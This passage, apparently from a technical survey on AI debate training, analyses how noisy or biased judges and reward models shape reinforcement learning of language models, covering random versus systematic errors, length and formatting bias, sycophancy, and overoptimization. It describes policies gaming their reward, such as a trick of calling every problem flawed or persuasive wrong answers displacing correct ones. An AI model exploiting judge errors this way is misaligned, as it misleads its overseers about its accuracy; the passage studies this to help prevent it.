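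This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent from round to round. Suppose instead that the judge accepts all the wrong answers with a certain feature and no others, and that a fifth of the wrong answers have this feature at the start. After the first round, every surviving wrong answer has it. If the policy keeps producing the feature, the judge accepts all the wrong answers from then on, while still rejecting a tenth of the correct ones. The share of correct answers rises from 20% to 53% as before, then falls to 50% and 48% in the next two rounds.

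Errors that a policy can trigger only some of the time do more harm than random errors but less than errors it can trigger every time. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" trigger work 80% of the time instead of always, the trigger delayed training substantially but no longer caused a full collapse.

### What the sign of J predicts

*Rate or Fate?* extends this reasoning to a full course of GRPO training. The model in the paper sorts the answers to a question into a few recurring approaches, some correct and some wrong, and tracks the total probability of the wrong ones. In the simplest version, with one correct and one wrong approach, this probability w changes at the rate

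dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, wrong answers die out. When J is zero, the policy has no tendency to improve or get worse, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. The policy must sometimes give a correct answer at the start, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears.

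The researchers call this "rate, not fate" because, as long as J is positive, noise slows training without changing where it ends. They estimate that training with a J = 0.5 judge takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. Their model also predicts that, as wrong answers become rarer, the remaining ones spread evenly over the different wrong approaches, so random errors don't build up any particular bad habit.

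Noise slows the final stage of training by more than a constant factor. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If it rejects any correct answers, the share eventually falls only as 1/t, so halving the remaining errors means doubling the total training time instead of multiplying it by about 1.4.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and the researchers flipped the results at random, separately for each answer. They trained for two passes through the problems with no KL penalty and repeated each setting five times. They then measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

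| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The results agree with the predicted directions. The judge with J = 0.7, which has the same error rates as the one in the filtering example, produced 73% of the perfect judge's improvement. However, the runs stopped before the noisy judges' policies had caught up, so we can't tell whether noise changes the final result of training. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a slightly misleading signal. One possible cause is that a deteriorating model writes longer answers, and the software gave zero reward to any answer it cut off. Some of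 those answers might have been correct, which would have made J lower than intended.

### Experiments with larger doses of noise

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and set the reward to the share of tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, with a fixed probability, they reversed every test result for all 16 answers to a problem. They made a new random draw each time a problem came up.

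They scored the policies on 90 other problems with the true test results, averaging two evaluations late in training. The policy trained without noise scored 0.890. The average loss stayed within 1 point with up to 20% of groups flipped, and was 2.0 points at 30%. These estimates are uncertain. At 20% flips, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Beyond 30%, the loss grew quickly. The best score at any point in training fell from 0.900 without noise to 0.817 at 40% flips and 0.599 at 50%.

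Even at 50% noise, where J is zero, the trained policy scores above the untrained model's 0.487. The researchers did not add noise to the penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code, so the policy could still learn to format its answers. Some of the improvement at lower noise rates may also have come from formatting.

These policies came closer to the noise-free result than those in *Rate or Fate?* partly because they trained for longer. *Rate or Fate?* made two passes through the training problems, while Plesner and colleagues' settings imply about 33 by the last of those evaluations. A policy that learns at 60% of the normal speed has time to catch up over 33 passes. In a preliminary check on multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting, the best score was 0.600 without noise and 0.603 with 30% flips. The untrained model had already scored 0.540, so this test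 had little room to show a loss.

Results in mathematics were similar. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems, also without a KL penalty. They added noise by flipping some questions, which meant reversing the rewards for all four sampled answers to each one. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% without noise and 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. Training collapsed when they flipped 50% of questions.

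Lv and colleagues doubt that averaging alone explains this tolerance. They suggest that a wrong answer often contains useful reasoning, so rewarding it by mistake still teaches the model something. To test this, they rewarded the model for using phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to", whether or not its answer was correct. The model reached 70.21% before it began reconsidering its answers so often that it ran out of space. This suggests that the model's tolerance of flipped rewards partly reflects ability it already had. A noisy judge would probably do more harm to a policy that had to learn something new from the verdicts.

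The same researchers trained policies on open-ended questions, using reward models that picked the better response 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. In head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the policy trained with the 85% reward model won only 4% more often than it lost against the 75% policy, but about 25% more often than it lost against the 65% policy. The reward models' errors arose naturally and may not have been random. The weaker reward models' scores also clustered more tightly around the middle, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

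*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) seems to contradict these findings. It reports that math accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose, with measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe level. But as *Checking the Checkers* points out, the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes. A policy could earn reward by repeating a particular wrong answer, so these errors were not random in the sense that matters here.

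### One answer or the whole group

In the experiments by Lv and Plesner, every answer to a question had the same chance of a wrong reward, and the rewards for that question were either all right or all wrong. Errors grouped this way are easier to tolerate under GRPO. Flipping a whole group of yes-or-no rewards reverses every advantage in it, so if this happens with probability e, the average update is 1 − 2e times the correct one.

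Flipping verdicts on single answers distorts the comparisons within a group. If the policy gets a hard question wrong in all 16 attempts, correct rewards make every advantage zero. Flipping the whole group gives all 16 answers a reward of 1, so the advantages are still zero. But if each verdict has its own 10% chance of flipping, there is an 81% chance that at least one wrong answer gets a reward. If the judge accepts only one of the 16 answers, that answer has an advantage of nearly 4, compared with 1 for an accepted answer in an evenly split group, so the update pushes hard towards an arbitrary wrong answer. On easy questions, a single false negative pushes just as hard against a correct answer. Over many updates these pushes have no common direction, but they add a lot of randomness to training.

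Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of flip at the same 10% rate. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.864 when they flipped each answer separately. For GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, the scores were 0.905, 0.900 and 0.866. Each single-answer setting had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, it counts against Lv and colleagues' view that single-answer flips slow learning but hardly affect the final result, which was their reason for flipping whole questions.

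Both patterns can occur in debate. If the critic overlooks a flaw in one debate, the mistake affects one answer, but if the judge misunderstands the question, the mistake can affect the whole group of answers. Automatic checkers seem to fall between these extremes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same question. Some of that correlation may arise because certain questions are harder to check.

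### When more training does not help

A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. The penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point with the same strength however good the judge is, while the pull towards correct answers shrinks with J. Let β be the weight on the penalty. The policy that maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence has these odds of giving a correct answer:

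final odds = starting odds × exp(J/β)

Suppose β is 0.25 and the policy starts with 20% correct answers. With a perfect judge, training ends at 93% correct. With J = 0.7 it ends at 80%, and with J = 0.3 at 45%. Further training doesn't change these figures. Multiplying β by J would restore the 93%, but it would also weaken the restraint on every other change to the policy. Developers who know the judge's error rates can correct the gradient instead.

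GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the numbers but not the pattern. *Rate or Fate?* shows that with a KL penalty and a positive J, the share of wrong answers settles between its starting value and zero. *Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise concludes that noise leads to a worse end point when the strength of the penalty stays fixed. In *Checking the Checkers*, random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of passes through the data and left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the probability of a word. Restoring clipping in a short run recovered about 6 points, so the noise alone did not cause the whole loss.

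Some models fail at noise levels where J is still well above zero. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 fell to zero when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. J is 0.4 at that noise level, which by itself would predict only slower learning. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, still learned with 40% flips, though more slowly than the 7B version. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. That is plausible, because J describes only the average update. A model that is rarely right produces few correct answers to reinforce, while the flips add just as much randomness.

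*Mirage or Method?* (2025) suggests that noise tolerance depends on how well a model's existing abilities fit the task. Qwen2.5-7B held up reasonably well under noisy rewards in mathematics, where it was already strong. On two other kinds of task that suited them, both models tested improved even with random rewards. A developer therefore cannot assume that the noise tolerance measured for one model and task applies to another.

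### False positives and false negatives at equal J

False positives and false negatives count equally in the formula for the average reward, but in *Rate or Fate?* false positives did more damage. At J = 0.3, the model gained 3.2 points when all the errors were false negatives and 1.8 when all were false positives.

Filtering shows one reason why. A judge that accepts 30% of correct answers and no wrong ones leaves only correct answers after one round, although it also discards most of the correct ones. A judge that accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones has the same J but multiplies the odds of a correct answer by only 1.43 per round. Three rounds raise the policy's accuracy from 20% to 26%, 34% and then 42%.

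In GRPO the difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 13% of the time, which is about the average at the start of the experiment. The judge with only false negatives accepts about 4% of all answers, so its rewards vary little and the division increases the effect of each acceptance. The judge with only false positives accepts about 74%, and its rewards vary more. By the formula J/σ, the first judge's push towards correct answers is about 2.3 times as strong. The actual gap is smaller with eight answers per group, because about 73% of the first judge's groups contain no accepted answer and produce no update.

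The same formula implies that the order reverses once the policy is right more than half the time, so that false negatives slow learning more than false positives at equal J. *Rate or Fate?* cites its results on the final stage of training as support for the view that false positives are worse, but those results support the opposite view, because the faster 1/t² decline requires a judge with no false negatives. The experiment's finding comes from one pair of settings and a policy that was wrong on most problems throughout.

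Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations, but they could not distinguish the effects of the two errors because they applied each kind to a whole group of answers at once. If only the false-positive error occurred, every answer in the group passed, and if only the false-negative error occurred, every answer failed. Either way the advantages were zero, so swapping the two rates did not change what the policy could learn about correctness.

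Early training is probably more relevant to debate, because developers want to use debate on questions that are hard for both the policy and the judge. Most of the debate-judge errors that Elasky and colleagues observed were false positives. A struggling policy would therefore tend to learn more slowly from those judges than from judges with the same J that were too strict, even if none of the errors were exploitable.

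### Why random rewards sometimes seem to work

Some models improve even when their rewards are random, which is puzzling if a judge with J = 0 teaches nothing. In the best-known case, described in *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

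One explanation is that clipping favours what the model already tends to do. The limit on each update is proportional to a word's current probability, so likely words can gain more in absolute terms than unlikely ones. With random rewards, this could strengthen a model's existing habits, including the code-like reasoning that works well for Qwen's mathematics models. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so training may just have brought out memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings behind these explanations as conflicting. *Checking the Checkers* still treats the question as open, and also cites evidence that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some strong models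 outside the Qwen family improve too.

In all of these explanations, the random rewards give the model no information about which answers are correct. The analysis based on J covers only the push from the verdicts, which averages zero at J = 0. It also assumes that updates are small enough for clipping not to matter. Something else, such as a bias in the algorithm, can still move the policy, and a model with strong abilities or memorized answers may score better as a result. When *Rate or Fate?* tested J = 0 on Python problems with a general-purpose Qwen model, the gain was only 0.6 points.

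The effect makes some evidence of noise tolerance hard to interpret. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. If a researcher trained this model on a poor judge's verdicts and its score rose by 20 points, the result would not show that the model had learned anything from the verdicts.

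## How a reward model learns the judge's consistent mistakes

Random errors average out as verdicts accumulate, but a mistake the judge repeats is a regular pattern in the labels. A reward model can learn that pattern just as it learns the judge's correct decisions.

### What the reward model estimates

Developers often fit a reward model to yes-or-no verdicts by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Suppose the judge accepts a certain kind of answer with probability q, and the reward model gives that kind of answer a score s between 0 and 1. The average loss is

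−q ln(s) − (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

and it is smallest when s = q. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answers are correct. That is why the score, with enough labels and a flexible enough model, converges to the judge's approval rate.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, the judge accepted 90% of the correct answers, all five wrong answers that claimed the problem was flawed, and 3 of the other 35 wrong answers. A reward model that could distinguish these three groups would score them 0.90, 1.00 and about 0.09. Random errors leave correct answers at the top of the ranking, but here the answers that claim the problem is flawed rank above them. A reward model that could recognize this trick but not correctness would do even worse, scoring answers that use the trick 1.00 and all others 0.60.

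More labels make these estimates more precise but don't correct the judge's errors. If the judge accepts 70% of wrong answers written in a confident tone, increasing the number of verdicts on such answers from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error from about 4.6 percentage points to 0.5, but the estimate still converges to 70%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of answers ranks each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. The voting rule called Borda count produces the same ranking.

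When judges disagree, the reward model's ranking can differ from what most of them would choose. Suppose 55% of judges rank a correct answer first, a hedged answer second and a wrong answer third. The other 45% share a misconception and rank the hedged answer first, the wrong one second and the correct one third. The correct answer wins 55% of its comparisons. The hedged answer wins 45% of the time against the correct answer and always beats the wrong one, so its average is 72.5%. The reward model therefore ranks the hedged answer first, even though most judges prefer the correct one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the classic criticism that Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

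### Length against correctness

Reward models that learn from comparisons usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score and predicts the judge's choice from the difference:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the judge prefers A with probability p, the score gap that fits is ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one of the same length 75% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference scores the correct answer higher by ln 3, or 1.10. When two answers are equally good but one is 100 words longer, the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.41. If every extra 100 words adds the same amount, 300 extra words add 1.22, which is more than correctness adds. The reward model then scores a wrong answer with 300 extra words above the correct one, and predicts that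 the judge would prefer it 53% of the time.

The effect of length may not add up as assumed. A real judge might like 100 extra words but dislike 300. If the training pairs never differed by more than 100 words, the data contain no evidence of that limit, and the reward model may extrapolate the trend. It would then reward length more than the judge does.

Human and model judges both show preferences of this kind. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a rule favouring longer responses matches about 57% of people's choices in two human preference datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Some of those longer responses were probably better, so the figure doesn't measure bias alone. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, comes closer to the example. When human annotators called a comparison a tie but the model judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the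 time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

Formatting can matter more than length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five model judges pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a syntax for headings, lists and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges preferred markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average.

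Here is what these preferences would be worth to a reward model that fitted them exactly:

| Preference | How often | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over wrong (example) | 75% | 1.10 |
| Longer by 100 words, equally good (example) | 60% | 0.41 |
| Longer, when people see a tie (*PRIMEAPE*) | 68.7% | 0.79 |
| Markdown over plain prose, same content (*Judging the Judges*) | 73–97% | 0.99–3.48 |

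For the judge with the strongest preference, formatting would count about three times as much as correctness does in the example. These judges were not reading debates, where a critic might draw attention to an answer's substance. But a critic has little reason to object to formatting, and an objection to length might not change the judge's mind.

A judge's bias can also depend on how the answer relates to the question. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied answers that endorse a user's false belief. They proved that a measure of the annotators' bias predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correction. In their experiments, the reward favoured agreement on a substantial share of prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that earlier work on existing human preference data also found that people were more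 likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

### Biases hidden from the reward model

A reward model whose only inputs are the question and the answer gets no information about who spoke last or how eloquent the critic was. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from mostly high-income customers. Because the inputs don't identify whose feedback it is, the reward model learns that people would rather not read about grants for low-income students.

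They did not study debate, but their analysis suggests what happens to a bias in the debate itself. The reward model learns the judge's average approval of each answer across all the debates it might have had. For a judge who favours whoever speaks last, with a coin toss deciding the order, the averages might look like this:

| | Accepted when the proposer speaks last | Accepted when the critic speaks last | Average |
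|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 35% | 5% | 20% |

Speaking order doesn't make any wrong answer score higher than another, so a policy can't exploit the bias through this reward model. The same reasoning applies to a critic whose eloquence varies independently of the answer.

That condition is easy to break. Suppose developers always place the new policy's answer first and an older model's answer second, and the judge favours the first position. The reward model never sees the positions, but it may learn to reward whatever distinguishes the new policy's writing from the older model's. Similarly, a critic may argue more forcefully against unconventional solutions than against familiar ones. The judge then rates unconventional solutions lower on average, and the reward model learns to score them lower even though it never sees the critiques.

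A hidden feature weakens the signal even when it is unrelated to the answer. Suppose the judge who otherwise prefers correct answers 75% of the time adds 1 to the score of whichever side speaks last. The judge then picks the correct answer 89% of the time when its defender speaks last and 52% of the time when its opponent does. The average is 71%, so the fitted score gap falls from 1.10 to 0.88. As with random flips, the reward model can still learn to rank correct answers higher, but it needs more labels.

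Researchers can neutralize position bias by randomizing the order, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did. How much this helps depends on the judge. *PRIMEAPE* found that model judges favoured the first position on every criterion and in both languages it reported separately, English and Urdu. In *Judging the Judges*, position bias was at most 0.04 for all five models, but four of them had a formatting bias of 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale, so randomizing the order for judges like these would remove only the smaller bias.

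Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't cancel out a judge's preference for formatting, length or a confident tone, because these features stay with an answer from one debate to the next. The reward model can detect them, and running more debates doesn't average out their effect.

### When learners copy their supervisors

How much of a supervisor's error a learner copies depends partly on how easily the learner can represent that error. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. They measured how much of the performance gap the strong student recovered. A score of 0% meant that it only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on true labels.

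On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT response people preferred, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10%. If a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required true labels.

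A smaller experiment on science questions, with simple linear classifiers as students, varied the kind of error while keeping the error rate the same. Some supervisors used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce their mistakes and was barely more accurate than they were. When the researchers replaced these mistakes with randomly flipped labels, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, which means that training removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

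Burns and colleagues also tested errors designed to be easy to learn. When they put the wrong labels on the longest prompts, students copied these errors much sooner than they copied a weak model's errors. When they wrote the supervisor's label into each prompt, students recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% on the original tasks.

More encouragingly, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did. But the researchers warned that this might not hold for supervision by people, because future models would probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. That skill could also help a reward model predict a human judge's mistakes.

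Later theory supports the warning about training for too long. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed small neural networks and found that, with abundant data, the student first corrects its supervisor's labels but may then get worse with further training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes that a strong student should avoid overfitting to weak supervision, and that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit how well the student can perform.

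### Wrong answers that the learner already favours

A learner can also absorb an error easily because it already tends to make the same one. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* shows this effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained with wrong answer keys drawn from its own mistakes. Before training, the researchers removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers that were actually correct, leaving 12,769 problems.

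After training, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. During training, however, it earned 149% more reward than the model trained on correct keys, because it already tended to produce the answers that the faulty key accepted. This high reward suggests that the policy exploited the faulty labels one question at a time, even though no single trick worked on every question. *Checking the Checkers* classes these labels as errors that a policy cannot exploit, and accuracy did decline gradually instead of collapsing.

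Training against a key of random answers, such as whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. This doesn't show that random judging errors are worse than systematic ones, because a random key rejects nearly every correct answer, so J is close to zero and the rewards contain almost no useful information. Accidental matches may have added to the damage, since GRPO gives a large advantage to the only accepted answer in a group.

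Human errors also reduced accuracy. The researchers corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. A method that adjusts rewards for a known error rate did not reliably close the gap, and on the mathematics problems it failed even with the true rate. The method assumes errors are spread evenly, but these depended on the question.

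None of these experiments used a reward model, but they suggest a risk for debate. A reward model that starts from a language model with the same misconceptions as the judge may learn them from only a few wrong verdicts. Model judges share many errors, as Kohli found with a panel of nine.

### Mistakes that depend on what the judge compares

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested systematic errors with a Bradley-Terry reward model. A simulated robot learned how to move using a teacher's choices between pairs of short clips. The teacher always knew which clip had the higher true reward, but the researchers reversed some of its choices, either at random or according to features of the clips.

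These are the average true rewards at the end of training with 30% of the choices reversed. Higher is better.

| Choices more likely to be wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random errors) | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Between similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Between clips that the reward model scores about equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Between clips that are similar and that the reward model scores about equally | 369 | 295 | 156 |

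On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, all three kinds of systematic error did more damage than random error, but on Walker none did. Each figure averages only five runs, which varied widely. The training method, RIME, tries to filter out wrong labels and was designed for random errors, so the table partly measures how well RIME detects each kind of error. Simpler methods without a filter often did better than RIME.

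An error does little harm when the two options have nearly the same true reward. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision model chose wrongly 45.8% of the time, almost as often as random guessing would. The robot still learned from its choices, finishing with a reward of −201, compared with −2,237 when the researchers reversed the same share of choices at random. Most of the model's mistakes were between nearly identical images, where the wrong choice hardly mattered. But with a larger model, which had a 7.0% error rate, the robot finished with a reward of −158, compared with −22 for random errors at the same rate. That comparison is weak because the larger models had only one run each.

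In debate, the harm from a judge's mistake depends on how much the two answers differ in true reward, not on how similar they look. Two proofs may differ by a single minus sign, with one correct and the other worthless. If the judge errs mostly on such pairs, its mistakes do far more harm than mistakes between two equally good essays.

### Can the reward model smooth over errors?

If the judge's errors follow no pattern that the reward model can represent, training on many verdicts can average them out, and the reward model may end up more accurate than the judge. A critic's occasional lapses may cause such errors.

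*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out when smoothing helps for linear learners trained with squared error. In the simplest case, the learner copies the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and drops the rest. Its own error is then the copied part plus whatever part of the truth it cannot represent. The paper compares two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. In the first, the learner's error is 3, lower than the supervisors'. In the second, it is 6, because the learner can represent the large component of the supervisors' error.

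When a reward model smooths the judge's verdicts, it can lose correct judgments as well as errors. Developers would use debate mainly on questions where correctness is hard to see from the answer alone. A reward model that reads only the question and the answer may struggle to represent correctness there, but it can easily represent length, tone and formatting. If so, it would lose some of what the judge learned from the critic and keep the judge's superficial biases. It might also apply a narrow mistake too widely. If the judge wrongly favors answers containing a certain phrase, but only in geometry problems, the reward model may learn to reward that phrase everywhere.

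Existing reward models rely on such features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and model judges for biases towards features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of all evaluations, and in more than half of those that tested for jargon or vagueness.

Smoothing is most useful when the judge's errors are scattered, correctness leaves signs that the reward model can recognize, and training stops before the reward model memorizes individual verdicts. A developer can't establish all of this from the verdicts alone. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but the truth differs. A student trained on a given supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Without true labels,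 any method for telling the two situations apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Independently checking whether a sample of answers is correct could help the developer tell them apart, but collecting more verdicts would not.

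## How optimization amplifies errors in the reward

A judge can be right about most answers and still train a policy to be wrong every time, as with the trick of calling every problem flawed. How often the policy is wrong depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward.

### A policy with three types of answer

Suppose a policy is right half the time. Most of its wrong answers are plainly wrong, but a few are persuasive.

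| Type of answer | Share at the start | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 90% |
| Plainly wrong | 48% | 20% |
| Persuasive but wrong | 2% | 98% |

The judge is right about 83% of these answers, and J is 0.67. Persuasive answers cause only about 12% of its mistakes.

A developer now trains the policy to maximize the proxy reward with a KL penalty of weight b. Each answer's proxy reward is the judge's approval rate, which a reward model can learn from enough verdicts. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/b), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same formula as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A smaller b means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

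| b | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) | Correct if false positives were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.57 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 0.90 | 0.6 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.91 | 0.7 | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.95 | 2.3 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 0.98 | 3.8 | 100% |

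Moderate optimization helps because it removes plainly wrong answers while persuasive wrong answers are still rare. With further optimization, accuracy collapses because the approval rate is 0.08 higher for persuasive wrong answers than for correct ones. The policy starts with 0.04 persuasive wrong answers for every correct one. Training multiplies that ratio by exp(0.08/b), which is about 2 at b = 0.1, 55 at b = 0.02 and 3,000 at b = 0.01. At b = 0.01, the judge is right about only 3% of the policy's answers.

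The last column shows the results for a judge that makes the same number of false positives but spreads them evenly, accepting each wrong answer 23% of the time. This judge has the same accuracy and J on the starting policy's answers, but optimizing against it produces a policy with nearly perfect accuracy.

Best-of-n shows the same pattern. If the developer keeps the answer with the highest approval rate, accuracy peaks at 88% with five answers and falls to 13% with 100, because a sample that large usually contains a persuasive wrong answer. With a single yes-or-no verdict on each answer, accuracy would level off at about 80%, because a persuasive wrong answer that gets a yes would score no higher than a correct answer that gets one.

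### Why the gains reverse

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general rule for how a trait spreads during training. Let s measure how much of the trait an answer has, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

This is a case of the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. A trait spreads if the answers that have it gain probability on average, whether or not the trait caused the gain.

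In the three-answer example, an answer gains probability when its reward is above the policy's current average. At the start the average is 0.57, so correct and persuasive answers both gain probability and plainly wrong ones lose it. Once the average reaches 0.90, correct answers no longer score above it, and from then on they lose probability to persuasive ones. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see it rise from 0.90 to 0.95 while accuracy fell from 93% to 31%.

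GRPO can speed up this late drift if the judge votes several times on each answer. Averaging eight votes reduces the random variation in rewards, so when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it enlarges the remaining difference between persuasive and correct answers. At the mix of answers reached with b = 0.1, the push towards persuasive answers is almost three times as strong with eight votes as with one. Averaging also strengthens the useful push against plainly wrong answers earlier in training.

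Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model was correct. The equation closely predicted how much the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training. In a simpler simulation, a trait that had no effect on reward still spread when it often accompanied good answers, and became rarer when it accompanied bad ones. If the wrong answers that a debate judge favours also tend to be long, training can therefore make the policy long-winded even if length doesn't affect the judge's decisions.

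### Overoptimization with perfect labels

Overoptimization means training past the point where further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI, who used models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judge with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score as the true reward.

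This trusted scorer compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked both its score and the trusted score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward followed these curves:

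best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, a distance of 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers per question. At 16 nats the whole gain would be gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000.

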